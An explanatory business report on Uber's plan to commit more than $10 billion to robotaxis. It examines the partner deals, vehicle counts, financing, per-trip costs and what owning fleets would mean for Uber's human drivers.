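# Uber's $10 billion robotaxi plan and what it means for its drivers

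## How Uber's driver-based business works

Uber Technologies is an American company whose app connects riders with drivers who have a car. It began in San Francisco in 2009 and now also delivers meals and groceries and arranges freight. For most of its history, Uber has owned almost none of the vehicles its passengers ride in. That is starting to change, because the company has committed more than $10 billion to self-driving cars and the firms that develop them.

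### One ride, from request to payout

A rider opens the app, types in a destination and sees a price. Uber's software bases that price on the expected distance and time, and on how many other people nearby want a car. It then offers the trip to a driver close by. The driver can turn the trip down but generally cannot charge more. When the ride ends, the rider pays Uber, which keeps part of the money and passes the rest to the driver.

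The driver supplies the car. Most drivers own theirs or are still paying off the loan, though some rent. Fuel, tyres, repairs and the car's loss of value come out of the driver's share. Time spent waiting for a request is unpaid and costs Uber almost nothing. In *Uber Earnings*, a note for the investment research firm Morningstar, Szumski (2026) attributes driver shortages outside the United States partly to high fuel prices.

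Drivers and Uber both pay for insurance. In the United States, drivers carry a personal policy, and Uber arranges commercial cover for the time between accepting a trip and dropping off the passenger. That cover is expensive enough to affect fares. Uber said in its *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), the script of its August report to investors, that it had used insurance savings to lower American prices and expected more savings from 2027 under a new California insurance law.

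Investors call this kind of business asset-light, meaning that it arranges a service without owning the expensive equipment that provides it. The Financial Times, in *Uber commits $10bn to robotaxis in strategy shift* (2026), credits Uber with pioneering the approach in the taxi trade. Uber can add a thousand cars by persuading a thousand more people to sign up, whereas a taxi firm would have to buy the cars. If demand then falls, Uber's drivers bear the cost of the idle cars.

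The arrangement's weakness is that Uber cannot order anyone to work. In the second quarter of 2026, its trip growth slowed by two percentage points. Uber attributed the whole slowdown to Brazil, its busiest market by number of trips, where jobs were plentiful and delivery apps were competing for the same motorcycle riders. Uber responded by moving money from attracting customers to attracting drivers.

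Drivers are free to log off, or to work for a competitor such as Lyft, because in most places they are independent contractors, which means they are legally self-employed and lack most of an employee's protections. In the United States, they generally have no guaranteed minimum wage, overtime pay or employer health insurance, though some states and cities have added partial substitutes, and a few have granted bargaining rights. Lederman (2026), in *Walmart and McDonald’s aren’t the SNAP kings anymore*, reported that Uber, Lyft and the delivery company DoorDash now lead in the number of workers on food stamps, though this may partly reflect how many people the apps sign up. HCAMag's *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (2026) describes the long-running dispute over whether such workers should count as employees as still unresolved.

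### What Uber keeps

The take rate is the share of what riders pay that Uber keeps. The usual calculation divides Uber's revenue by its gross bookings, the total that customers pay before drivers, couriers and restaurants get their part. By the Financial Times' reading of Uber's earnings reports, the rate rose from about 23% at the end of 2020 to 30% at the end of 2025. At the higher rate, Uber would keep about $1.40 more of a $20 fare. The newspaper describes the company as squeezing more out of its drivers.

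Uber replied that the 30% includes insurance. It told the newspaper that its take rate in the United States was under 20% after subtracting insurance and incentives, which are mostly bonuses for drivers and discounts for riders. On the same fare, that would leave Uber less than $4.

Both numbers can be correct, because Uber's reply covers only one country and leaves out money that the company collects and passes on to insurers. The lower figure better reflects how much Uber makes from a ride, but the higher one is more relevant to drivers, since money that goes to insurers doesn't reach them either. A single net figure for one date cannot show whether Uber's cut has grown without the same calculation for 2020.

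Uber's take rate, the ratio of its revenue to bookings, also depends on accounting. In 2026 Uber changed its business model in the United Kingdom and began subtracting payments to British drivers from revenue instead of counting them as costs. According to Uber, the switch lowered the take rate in Mobility, its rides division, by about four percentage points without affecting the underlying economics. The 30% take rate for the end of 2025 therefore still included money passed on to British drivers, and some of the rise since 2020 may be due to accounting. Likewise, a lower take rate in 2026 does not mean that drivers are getting more.

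Less than half of what Uber keeps from fares is profit. Uber measures Mobility's operating margin against bookings, and in the second quarter of 2026 it was 7.6%, or about $1.50 on a $20 fare, before the company's central costs.

### The number of drivers

Uber says a record 10.2 million drivers and couriers earned over $25 billion through its app in the second quarter of 2026. The company had reported 5.4 million in its results for the end of 2022, according to *How Many Uber Drivers Are There?*, a page on The Rideshare Guy, a website for drivers.

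These are worldwide totals, and they include people who deliver food and never carry a passenger. Delivery bookings came within $1 billion of ride bookings in the third quarter, as Szumski notes. Uber's trip counts also include deliveries, as do the 4.1 billion trips reported for that quarter in *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing.

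Dividing the $25 billion by 10.2 million people gives roughly $2,450 each for three months, or about $190 a week, before the costs of running a vehicle. This average describes hardly anyone. It combines full-time drivers in New York with people who deliver a few meals at weekends, and motorcycle taxis with limousines. (An average trip in Uber Black, the premium service, costs the rider over 15 times as much as an average motorcycle trip.)

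A count of people who drive passengers in the United States would be more useful for this report, because Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, does most of its business there. The best available figure is from 2019, when Uber claimed 1 million American drivers. The Rideshare Guy still relies on that figure but supposes the number has since grown a lot, so nobody can yet say precisely how many American livelihoods are at stake.

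### Robotaxis, and the unit that Uber sold

A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers. Autonomous vehicle (AV) is the wider term for any self-driving vehicle, including trucks and delivery robots. Engineers class robotaxis as Level 4, meaning they need no human driver within a defined area or set of conditions. They are still rare. S&P Global Mobility, a car-market forecaster, puts sales of Level 4 vehicles for ride services at fewer than 10,000 in 2025 and expects roughly 500,000 a year by 2035, which would still be less than 1% of all light vehicles.

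Building a robotaxi usually takes at least two companies. An AV developer makes the driving system, the software and sensors that do the driver's job, and a carmaker supplies the vehicle. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, develops its own system and puts it in other firms' cars. Its newest model, the Ojai, is a van from the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr that costs about $75,000 less to produce than the Jaguar it replaces, according to The Next Web's *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after nearly three years* (2026). Nuro, a Californian developer, supplies the system for Lucid's electric cars in a partnership that Uber helped to arrange. Tesla and Amazon-owned Zoox each make both the car and the software. Other developers include Wayve in Britain and Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai in China.

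In 2015, Uber recruited leading robotics experts to set up a self-driving unit, later named the Advanced Technologies Group. According to S&P Global Mobility, Uber wanted to cut costs by replacing human drivers with its own system. In 2019, SoftBank, Toyota and the parts maker Denso invested $1 billion in the unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion. But the unit lost a great deal of money, and one of its test cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

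In December 2020 Uber sold the unit to Aurora, a self-driving startup, in a deal worth about $4 billion. It also invested $400 million in Aurora and ended up with a 26% stake. The sale was part of chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi's push for profitability. Uber made its first annual profit in 2023, after more than $30 billion in operating losses. But the sale left Uber without a driving system of its own, and it now depends on other companies for every robotaxi on its app.

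### Why robotaxis threaten an intermediary

A driver with one car has no practical way to find passengers across a city without an intermediary like Uber. Riders use Uber because it has many drivers, and drivers use it because it has many riders, so a new company that wants to replace it has to recruit both groups at once.

A company with thousands of robotaxis has no drivers to recruit and can afford to build and advertise its own app. Passengers who book through that app pay Uber nothing. Nick Jones, an analyst at the bank BNP Paribas, told the Financial Times that the medium-term problem for Uber's investors is "why this industry doesn't ultimately go direct to consumer".

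The three American companies that most worry investors all have their own apps. Tesla held talks with Uber, but Khosrowshahi said they ended without a deal because Tesla wanted to build its service alone. Zoox signed a partnership with Uber in 2026, but its chief technology officer, Jesse Levinson, said Zoox would still run its own app in every market where its vehicles operate.

Waymo matters most because it is already large. By the middle of 2026 it had about 4,000 vehicles and was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week. On 1 September it opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, which brought it to 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, a record for the state. Waymo's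 total is tiny beside the more than 300 million trips and deliveries Uber handles worldwide each week, but Waymo's rides are concentrated in a few big cities.

Waymo has also been pulling away from Uber. Its cars left Uber's app in Phoenix in May 2026 after nearly three years, though just over a dozen vehicles had ever taken part. Austin and Atlanta are a more serious loss because riders there can book a Waymo only through Uber. In July, Uber confirmed that Waymo had given notice that it plans to open its own app in both cities in January 2028. The present fleet stays on Uber until at least May 2028. TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal* (2026) quotes an Uber spokesperson saying that the end of exclusivity would let Uber bring in other developers. Uber also had complaints about the partnership, including its economics and Waymo's safety record, according to The Next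 Web's *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026). Uber's shares fell more than 4% on the day of the news.

Uber argues that robotaxi companies will want its customers even if they have their own apps, because a second source of requests would keep their cars busier. A robotaxi costs its owner money even when it is empty, and demand for rides rises and falls through the day. Hubbard gives the argument some support, reporting that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. However, human drivers also travel empty between fares, and nobody has shown how much Uber's requests would reduce Waymo's empty miles. Neel Mehta, an investor at G2 Capital, told the Financial Times that he accepted the logic but questioned whether the arrangement would still make financial sense after Uber took its cut. Uber has not disclosed the size of its cut on driverless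 rides.

Market shares so far do not show Uber collapsing. The data firm YipitData estimated that in February 2026 Uber had 62% of the San Francisco market and Waymo about 16%. Waymo's share across all the American areas where it operated was about 7%. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, relays YipitData's June estimates from Business Insider. Waymo had an estimated 15% of gross bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, slightly below its highs of 16%, 17% and 19% in the preceding months. Because these are an outside firm's estimates and Waymo kept expanding its service areas, a change of a point or two means little.

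Uber says that its share in those three cities was higher in August 2026 than a year before, even inside the zones where robotaxis operate. If Waymo also gained share over that year, Lyft and the smaller services lost it. Lower prices may have helped Uber, since Los Angeles and San Francisco were among the American markets where its prices fell most. Recent national figures are harder to find. *Uber Statistics*, a 2024 compilation by the marketing site Backlinko, put Uber's share of the American market at 76%, and *The Mobility Stack* (2026), a consumer survey by the investment bank William Blair, still had Uber in the lead in the second quarter of 2026.

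Investors worry that Uber is moving toward owning robotaxis. Szumski would prefer it to take part through asset-light partnerships, with other companies owning the cars. But he thinks each city that Waymo enters alone makes it more likely that Uber will have to finance robotaxis itself and carry them on its own balance sheet.

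## What the $10 billion commitment consists of

Uber had begun promising that finance months before Szumski wrote. On 15 April 2026 the Financial Times used analysts' estimates and people familiar with the deals to calculate that Uber was on track to spend more than $7.5 billion on robotaxi fleets and more than $2.5 billion on stakes in its partners over the next few years. The total of more than $10 billion exceeded Uber's 2025 free cash flow of $9.8 billion, the cash left after running costs and equipment purchases.

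The agreements depend on Uber's partners reaching certain milestones in deploying robotaxis, which protects Uber from paying for technology that fails or arrives late. If Uber spends less than planned, it could be a bad sign that partners missed their milestones and Uber didn't get the cars.

News reports often merge five quantities: the money Uber has spent, the money it has promised on conditions, the vehicles it has ordered, the vehicles its partners have promised, and the vehicles on the road. The amount spent is the hardest to establish because Uber's August investor update gave no running total. The announcements of its deals with the carmakers Lucid and Rivian state no technical milestone for $800 million of the investment. Of that, $300 million for Rivian still needed regulators' approval when the companies announced it.

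### Uber's own figure

In written remarks to investors on 5 August, Uber said it expected to commit over $10 billion "over the coming years" to equity investments, infrastructure and vehicle offtake commitments. An offtake commitment is a promise to buy, or guarantee the sale of, a set number of vehicles.

This supports the newspaper's estimate but doesn't quite match it. The Financial Times wrote that Uber had committed the money, while Uber said it expected to commit it. Uber also counted infrastructure, while the newspaper counted only fleets and stakes, so the two totals may not cover the same things, though they are close.

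Chief financial officer Balaji Krishnamurthy told analysts the same day, on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), that the sum covered several years and that Uber had already announced most of it over the previous year or so. The August figure was therefore largely a total for existing deals, and adding it to the April calculation would count the same money twice.

Krishnamurthy divided the spending into two parts. One part buys shares in companies that write self-driving software. Uber usually ties these investments to milestones, and in return it learns about a developer's plans and gets priority access to the technology when it is ready. He said that for every dollar Uber had invested, its partners had raised another $2.50 from other investors, and he partly credited Uber's role as lead backer. The ratio is weak evidence of Uber's influence, because a promising developer would attract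 both Uber and the other investors anyway.

The rest of the money is meant to get cars onto the streets. Uber will use its balance sheet to support fleet operators (the companies that charge, clean and repair robotaxis), to secure property, and to give carmakers the commitments they want before they build. A carmaker takes a risk when it prepares a factory for a vehicle with few possible buyers, and Uber takes on some of that risk by committing to buy the cars. The commitment can cost Uber much less than its stated value, or nothing, if a fleet operator or an investment fund later buys them. If no other buyer appears, Uber could pay the full amount.

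### Lucid and Nuro

Uber's largest known order is with Lucid, an American maker of luxury electric cars. Under the original July 2025 deal, Uber was to invest $300 million and take about 20,000 Gravity SUVs that use Nuro's driving system. S&P Global (2026) gives 20,000 as the minimum, and Fortune (2026) as the maximum. The deal differed from the earlier partnerships that Fortune describes, in which developers owned and ran the cars they offered through Uber's app.

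Lucid (2026) announced in April 2026 that Uber had raised its purchase commitment to at least 35,000 vehicles and would invest another $200 million in Lucid, for a total of $500 million. The vehicles are only for Uber's robotaxi service. At the same time, an affiliate of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund agreed to invest another $550 million in Lucid. Khosrowshahi said Uber was also deepening its commitments to Nuro, but the announcement gives no amount.

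The Financial Times estimated that the Lucid deal would probably cost Uber at least $2 billion, or about $57,000 for each of the 35,000 cars. Khosrowshahi put the price at $70,000 to $80,000 per car on the August call, which would bring the total to between $2.45 billion and $2.8 billion. He did not say whether his price included Nuro's equipment.

When Lucid announced the 35,000 vehicles, it didn't give a delivery schedule or say how many would be Gravity SUVs rather than a smaller midsize model, which it plans to sell from under $50,000. The split matters to Uber because Khosrowshahi was counting on the midsize car to make each robotaxi more profitable.

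That car is now late, and Lucid is in trouble. In June its new chief executive cut 18% of the company's American jobs and a shift at its Arizona factory, and its chief operating officer left (De Lombaerde, 2026, *New Lucid CEO Cutting 18% of U.S. Jobs, Arizona Plant Shift*). Lucid had cut 12% of its workforce only four months earlier (Carscoops, 2026, *Lucid To Lay Off 18% Of Its US Workforce*). In August the chief executive postponed the midsize launch and announced more cost cuts (De Lombaerde, 2026, *Lucid Eyes Massive Cost Cuts, Operational Reset*).

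On the August call, a Bank of America analyst asked Khosrowshahi whether Lucid could still supply the cars. Khosrowshahi called the cuts tough but necessary. He said that Nuro's and Lucid's engineers were working well together, and that the Public Investment Fund was a patient backer with money in both Lucid and Uber. This may all be true, but Khosrowshahi also had a financial reason to sound confident. Uber held 11.5% of Lucid in April, according to *LCID Stock Pops After Hours As Uber Loads Up On More Shares* (Ashraf, 2026), and doubting Lucid publicly would have hurt the value of that stake.

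The Saudi fund's support makes Lucid less likely to run out of money, but it does not make the midsize car arrive any sooner. If Lucid never delivers the cars, Uber would presumably not have to pay for them, but its $500 million investment would be worth much less and it would have to find another supplier.

### Rivian

Uber's other big order is for a Rivian car that does not yet drive itself. In March 2026 the two companies announced that Uber would invest up to $1.25 billion in Rivian, an American electric-car maker, by the end of 2031. Uber committed the first $300 million, subject to regulatory approval. The remaining $950 million depends on Rivian reaching self-driving milestones by specific dates. Fortune describes the requirements as undisclosed, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding they are.

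The companies presented the deal as one for up to 50,000 robotaxis based on Rivian's R2, a midsize SUV. The terms are more modest:

- Uber "or its fleet partners" expect to buy 10,000 of them. By Fortune's account, which draws on regulatory filings, the purchase depends on Rivian meeting development and validation milestones.
- The companies may negotiate the purchase of up to 40,000 more from 2030. An option to negotiate obliges neither side to agree on a price, or on any cars at all.

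Uber and Rivian's own forecast is also well below 50,000. If Rivian reaches every milestone, they expect "thousands" of its robotaxis in 25 cities by the end of 2031.

Rivian is designing its own car, computer and driving software, whereas Lucid relies on Nuro for the software. Khosrowshahi praised Rivian's approach because one company controls the whole design. The approach also leaves Uber without an obvious substitute if Rivian's software falls behind. Rivian has since begun delivering ordinary R2s to customers, which removes some manufacturing risk. But De Lombaerde notes that Rivian laid off some workers shortly before Lucid's June cuts.

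In return for its money, Uber gets some protection against developers going directly to passengers. Rivian's robotaxis will be available only through Uber's app. According to Fortune, the carmaker has also promised that for a set period it won't supply driverless cars to companies that compete directly with Uber for riders. Uber has no such protection against Waymo, Tesla or Zoox.

### Wayve, Waabi and charging sites

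Less information is public about the other deals. Uber has invested in Wayve, the British developer, and in Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks and is moving into robotaxis. The chipmaker Nvidia has invested in both companies alongside Uber. The Financial Times does not give the amount of either Uber investment.

When the newspaper made its calculation, Waabi and Uber were still finalising an agreement with a carmaker to equip 25,000 robotaxis, so no carmaker had yet committed to building them. Wayve is closer to carrying passengers. Uber says Wayve's vehicles received private hire licences in London in August, but the licences don't show how many cars Uber will pay for.

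Charging sites probably fall under infrastructure in Uber's total, along with depots and other property. Uber listed charging among the things a robotaxi business needs and among the services it offers to partners, but it gave no cost for charging in its written remarks or on the call. It also gave no cost for AV Labs, a team it set up in 2026 to run hundreds of sensor-equipped cars. The team collects driving data and shares it with developers so that each does not have to gather its own. Uber says it is not trying to build a driving system again.

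The published terms account for much, but not all, of the Financial Times' $10 billion figure. Lucid and Rivian could receive up to $1.75 billion of the $2.5 billion or more in stakes, which leaves at least $750 million for Wayve, Waabi, Nuro and others. At $75,000 a car, the middle of Khosrowshahi's range for Lucid, the 45,000 vehicles from Lucid and Rivian would cost about $3.4 billion, and Waabi's 25,000 would add $1.9 billion. That leaves more than $2 billion of the $7.5 billion in fleet spending unexplained, and the newspaper did not publish a list of what it counted.

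### Whose 120,000 cars?

In August, Uber wrote that its partners had "committed approximately 120,000 vehicles to the Uber network over the coming years". Many readers took this to mean that Uber was buying the cars itself.

TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026) combines three separate figures in its title. Uber expects to commit the $10 billion over several years, to companies and infrastructure as well as vehicles. Partners have committed to the 120,000 vehicles, also over several years. Uber hoped to offer robotaxis in 15 cities by the end of 2026, long before most of those vehicles could be built.

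Still, when Uber's finance chief, Krishnamurthy, described how Uber would use its balance sheet to support fleet operators and carmakers, he cited the 120,000 vehicles and said "a lot of that" would be an example. Uber may therefore end up buying or guaranteeing many of them. Cost alone does not rule this out, since $7.5 billion would pay for 100,000 cars at $75,000 each. But Uber has not said that it will buy all 120,000, and its public orders total far fewer.

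Some of the vehicles will come from developers that bring their own fleets. In February 2026, Uber and the Chinese developer WeRide announced that they would deploy at least 1,200 robotaxis in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh, according to AltexSoft's *Uber Highlights Autonomous Vehicles in Q4 and Full-Year 2025 Results*. The table lists this deal with the others that have public vehicle numbers.

| Deal | Vehicles | Terms when announced or reported |
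|---|---|---|
| Lucid and Nuro | At least 35,000 | Purchase commitment by Uber |
| Rivian, first phase | 10,000 | Uber or its fleet partners to buy, if Rivian meets milestones |
| Rivian, from 2030 | Up to 40,000 | Option to negotiate |
| Waabi | 25,000 | Carmaker agreement not yet final |
| WeRide | At least 1,200 | Joint deployment plan for three Gulf cities |

These deals come to about 71,000 vehicles without Rivian's option and about 111,000 with it. Both figures are below 120,000, so Uber is probably counting other partners as well. Uber gave no breakdown in its August remarks. If the 120,000 includes the 40,000 that Uber and Rivian have yet to negotiate, a third of the total has no buyer or price.

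Bloomberg's *Uber Eyes 100,000 Nvidia-Based Robotaxis Starting in 2027* (2025) reported that Uber aimed to eventually have 100,000 vehicles that use Nvidia's technology. This was a goal, not an order for vehicles. Adding this figure to the 120,000 could count the same cars twice, because Nvidia supplies technology for other companies' vehicles.

Far fewer driverless cars are on the road. Khosrowshahi expected about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on Uber's app by the end of 2026, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026), a French report on the company's November results. Szumski gives the same figure. That is about 0.6% of the 120,000 and less than a fifth of the fleet Waymo already had in mid-2026. The 700 include vehicles that developers supply, so Uber has not bought all of them.

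### Where the money is to come from

Uber can afford the plan if it spends the money gradually. It generated a record $10.1 billion of free cash flow in the twelve months to June 2026 and another $2.54 billion in the third quarter, according to ABC Bourse. At the end of June it also had $5.4 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its other investments, mostly shares in listed companies, were worth $12.5 billion, although their value can change quickly.

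The robotaxi plan competes with other uses for this money. Uber aims to spend about half its free cash flow on share buybacks, which would leave around $5 billion a year at the current rate. It also spent about $4 billion in the second quarter on a stake in Delivery Hero, a German food delivery group, and plans to buy the rest of the company in the second half of 2027 with existing funds and new debt.

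Uber has not published a year-by-year schedule for the $10 billion. Spending will probably be uneven, because most of the money is for vehicles and payments will come due when carmakers deliver them. Over five years, the average would be $2 billion a year, or about a fifth of Uber's recent free cash flow. Cars that Uber buys for itself would normally count as equipment, so buying them would leave less free cash flow for other uses. Krishnamurthy told analysts that the plan would affect profits as deployment approached and that Uber would quantify the effect later.

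Uber does not intend to pay for everything itself. It told investors in August that it was considering bringing in outside money, and Krishnamurthy said it was already working with financial firms on possible structures. Khosrowshahi expects fleet managers, large investors and private lenders to finance robotaxis much as they now finance data centres. For example, a fund might buy the cars and earn its return from fares, so Uber could spend its own money on the next order.

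As of August these were intentions. Lenders will want to know how much a robotaxi earns, how long it lasts and what it is worth second-hand, and a few hundred vehicles provide little evidence. Uber's early spending is partly an attempt to produce that evidence. The Financial Times reports that Khosrowshahi told investors in February that Uber was "putting our capital up in order to guarantee supply" and would keep making such commitments. If outside investors hold back, Uber will have to pay for more of the cars itself or accept a smaller fleet.

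The explanation Uber gave for its savings in August 2026 does not support counting its September staff cuts as another source of money for robotaxis. Krishnamurthy said in August that Uber was hiring more slowly because AI tools had made its engineers more productive, and that it had cut staff by 10% to 20% in a couple of departments to make them more effective. He described the savings from those cuts as modest. He said Uber would put some of the money back into its marketplace to benefit customers, drivers and couriers, and did not mention robotaxis.

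## What changes when Uber pays for the cars

Uber would use only part of its $10 billion to buy cars. Ownership matters because the owner loses money when a car sits idle, as Uber's drivers do now.

### What counts as owning a fleet

A company owns a fleet when it holds legal title to the vehicles. It buys them with its own money or borrowed money, bears the loss in value as they age, and keeps the money if it sells them. It also decides where they operate and which apps they appear on, unless it has given up those rights by contract.

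Uber can spend heavily on robotaxis without owning one. It can guarantee that a manufacturer's cars will be bought, known as an offtake commitment, but a fleet operator may end up buying them. If Uber runs a depot, it pays for the site and the chargers, while the cars may belong to Waymo or a bank. Shares in a developer give Uber part of that company's value but no claim on its vehicles. Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (February 2026) lists all of these as ways to invest and adds that the company "may purchase some vehicles directly" in the first years.

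Exclusive supply deals also give Uber some of the control an owner would have. Khosrowshahi said on Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) that the first 25,000 passenger vehicles with Waabi's system would be available only through Uber. That keeps those vehicles off competing apps, no matter who owns them.

Uber can take on risk even when someone else owns the cars. Suppose a pension fund buys a thousand robotaxis and rents them to Uber for five years at a fixed price. Uber would owe the same rent however few people rode in them. American accounting rules would also generally put a lease like that on Uber's balance sheet.

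S&P Global calls Uber's current approach a "hybrid asset model". The label fits because Uber is likely to own some robotaxis, rent or guarantee others, and only take bookings for the rest.

### Waymo's cars and Lucid's cars

In February 2026, when a rider in Austin ordered an Uber, the company's software sent either a human driver or a Waymo. Riders could not yet choose a robotaxi from the menu. Uber quoted and collected the fare. Waymo owned the car, and in the early partnerships that Fortune describes, the developer also ran the vehicles. If the car sat empty, Waymo took the loss, unless its contract with Uber guaranteed it some income.

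A Lucid that Uber buys would look much the same to the rider, but Uber would bear the loss if the car sat empty all afternoon. Someone would have to pay Nuro for the driving system, and a fleet operator would look after the car. Khosrowshahi claimed in February that Uber has the world's largest network of such operators.

| Arrangement | Owner | Day-to-day operator | Who sets the fare | Who loses when the car is idle |
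|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with own car | Driver | Driver | Uber | Driver |
| Waymo booked through Uber | Waymo | Waymo, on Fortune's description | Uber | Waymo, unless Uber guarantees income |
| Waymo booked through Waymo's app | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo |
| Lucid that Uber buys and keeps | Uber | Fleet operator | Uber | Uber |
| Lucid that an investor buys | Investor | Fleet operator | Uber | Investor or Uber, depending on the contract |

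Rivian's first 10,000 cars could fall into either of the last two rows, since the buyer may be Uber or one of its fleet partners. Zoox is closer to Waymo. Its vehicles first appeared on Uber in autumn 2026, according to *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* (Singh, 2026). Singh describes Khosrowshahi's plan as leaving developers to compete over the car while Uber handles booking, dispatch and payment.

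The two arrangements also carry different risks. Waymo can take its cars elsewhere, as it did in Phoenix and may do in Austin and Atlanta from 2028. Uber would then lose the bookings, but it wouldn't have to pay for unused cars. No partner can withdraw the Lucids that Uber owns, but Uber can't return them if demand is low. Fortune adds that an owner takes on operational risk, because the driving system may perform badly or cause an accident.

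Buying cars may also have strained Uber's relationship with Waymo. On Uber's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the analyst Michael Morton of MoffettNathanson said some investors saw the Lucid deal as a bad sign for that relationship. Khosrowshahi replied that Uber benefits from every extra driver on its app, human or robotic. In March 2026, Fortune wrote that it was still unclear whether companies like Waymo would see Uber as more of a rival. Waymo gave notice in July, but it already ran its own app in other cities and had reasons to want one in Austin regardless of what Uber bought.

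### What the car costs per trip

The price of a car can come to only a few dollars a trip when it is spread over several years of rides. If a $75,000 Lucid lasts five years and is then worth nothing, it loses $15,000 of its value each year, or about $41 a day. The car then costs $1.64 a trip at 25 trips a day, or $3.42 at 12 trips a day.

Both trip counts are realistic. In August 2026, Khosrowshahi said that a robotaxi on Uber often made somewhere from the mid-20s to the low 30s in trips a day. In February, Uber estimated that robotaxis on its app in Austin and Atlanta made more than twice as many trips a day as robotaxis in Los Angeles, where companies ran them on their own apps. If the Uber cars made 25 trips a day, the Los Angeles cars made about 12 at most.

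These are Uber's estimates, and it wants developers to believe that its app keeps cars busy. The robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta were also easier to keep busy, because a few hundred cars could draw on all of Uber's local customers. Finding 25 trips a day for each of 35,000 cars would be much harder. Uber reported that trips per car stayed stable as it added vehicles and widened the service areas, but the fleets were still small.

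The five-year life is a guess, and a busy car may wear out sooner. Suppose each trip is five miles long and the car drives another five miles empty to reach the next passenger, roughly the proportion that Waymo records in California. At 25 trips a day, the car would cover more than 450,000 miles in five years. If it wore out at 300,000 miles, it would complete 30,000 trips at a cost of $2.50 each. The car making 12 trips a day would last the full five years, covering about 219,000 miles, and would still cost $3.42 a trip. Keeping a car busy therefore saves money, but less than it would if every car lasted five years.

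Neither figure includes the cost of running a robotaxi service:

- The developer will want payment for its driving system, perhaps as a fee per mile or a share of the fare.
- The car needs electricity, cleaning, repairs and somewhere to park.
- Staff have to help remotely when a car gets stuck.
- Insurance has to cover the car at all times, since there is no driver with a personal policy.
- Lenders charge interest. At an assumed 8% on an average debt of half the purchase price, interest would add about 33 cents a trip at 25 trips a day, or 68 cents at 12.

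### How that compares with paying a driver

On a $20 fare, Uber takes 30%, which leaves the driver about $14 to cover both their work and the car. If the car were a robotaxi Uber owned, Uber would keep that $14 but pay the car's costs.

After the price of the car and the interest, about $12 of the $14 would remain at 25 trips a day, and about $9.90 at 12 trips. That has to cover everything else on the list, although some of the insurance is already in Uber's $6. The calculation assumes that robotaxis can charge what human drivers charge now.

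They apparently can't in Los Angeles. Uber estimated in February that robotaxi rides there cost about 20% less than equivalent trips on UberX, its standard service. A trip that costs $20 on UberX would bring in $16 as a robotaxi ride. If Uber still kept $6 and the car made 12 trips a day, only about $5.90 of each fare would remain for software, charging, cleaning, remote staff and the rest of the insurance. In San Francisco, Uber estimated that robotaxi fares were at least 15% above UberX and that each car made about twice as many trips as in Los Angeles. If the UberX fare were the same in both cities, a Los Angeles robotaxi would take in only about a third as much a day as one in San Francisco.

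Khosrowshahi is more confident. He told analysts in February that the agreements Uber was then signing would be profitable at current fares once the services reached a large scale. He expected lower margins at first, as with Uber's other new products. He may be right, but this depends on fares not falling, and companies with thousands of cars may cut prices to fill them.

Outsiders can't check the claim without knowing Uber's share of a driverless fare, and Uber still gave no figure when it discussed robotaxis in its August remarks.

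The take rate will be a poor guide to the profitability of any cars that Uber owns. On a ride in its own car, Uber would have no driver to pay and would probably count the whole fare as revenue. Its take rate on that ride would be close to 100%, even if the car lost money. A large enough fleet could raise the company's overall take rate without any change in what drivers receive.

### Who pays for an empty car

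Unlike a waiting driver, an Uber-owned Lucid costs the company money even when it has no passengers. If each car lost $15,000 in value a year, that would be about $41 a day. If Uber bought and kept all 35,000 Lucids, the total would be $525 million a year, not including charging and cleaning.

Uber could absorb that, since its adjusted operating income was $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. But investors would notice, partly because Uber has changed how it reports profit. Until the end of 2025 its preferred measure was adjusted EBITDA, which doesn't subtract the declining value of equipment. In February Uber told investors it would switch to adjusted operating income, which does, so the new measure will include much of the cost of owning a fleet.

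When Uber owns the cars, it also has to decide how many it needs. Axios' *Future of Mobility* newsletter points out that idle robotaxis cost the fleet's owner money, while having too few cars means lost fares and unhappy customers. Uber has rarely had to make that choice with drivers, but it has to order cars long before it knows what demand will be.

Uber's main answer is to use robotaxis for steady demand and human drivers for the peaks. Axios reports that Uber could also use robotaxis to deliver food at quiet times. That would bring in some money, though a meal delivery earns less than many rides and someone still has to load and unload the food.

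The cost of idle cars also gives Uber a reason to favour its own vehicles. Once it has paid for a Lucid, another trip costs it little more than electricity, wear and any fee to Nuro. Sending a driver on a $20 trip costs it about $14. At quiet times, Uber would usually make more by sending the robotaxi and leaving the driver to wait. It still has some reason to keep giving drivers trips, because those who get too few will log off or work for Lyft, and Uber needs them when demand is high. Uber has less reason to favour a Waymo over a driver, and may even prefer the driver, depending on how much of the fare Waymo takes.

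Uber would bear the cost when its own cars sit idle, but drivers would still bear the cost of their own idle time, which might even increase.

### Is Uber leaving the gig model?

The Financial Times describes the spending as a break from Uber's asset-light "gig economy" model. Under that model, Uber does not own the cars, and the people who do the work are self-employed and earn money only when there is a trip. Uber could own cars and still keep its workers on those terms.

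The newspaper has a good case about the cars. For every Lucid it buys, Uber would take on costs that drivers now bear, but it would not need a driver who can log off, reject a trip or switch to a competitor. Zach Greenberger, the chief executive of Nexar, told Smart Cities Dive in April 2026 that Uber was "trading margin simplicity for structural control". Nexar sells technology for self-driving cars, so he has a commercial interest in the shift, but his description is accurate. Uber's profit on a driver's trip is a cut of the fare, but its profit on a robotaxi trip depends on dozens of costs.

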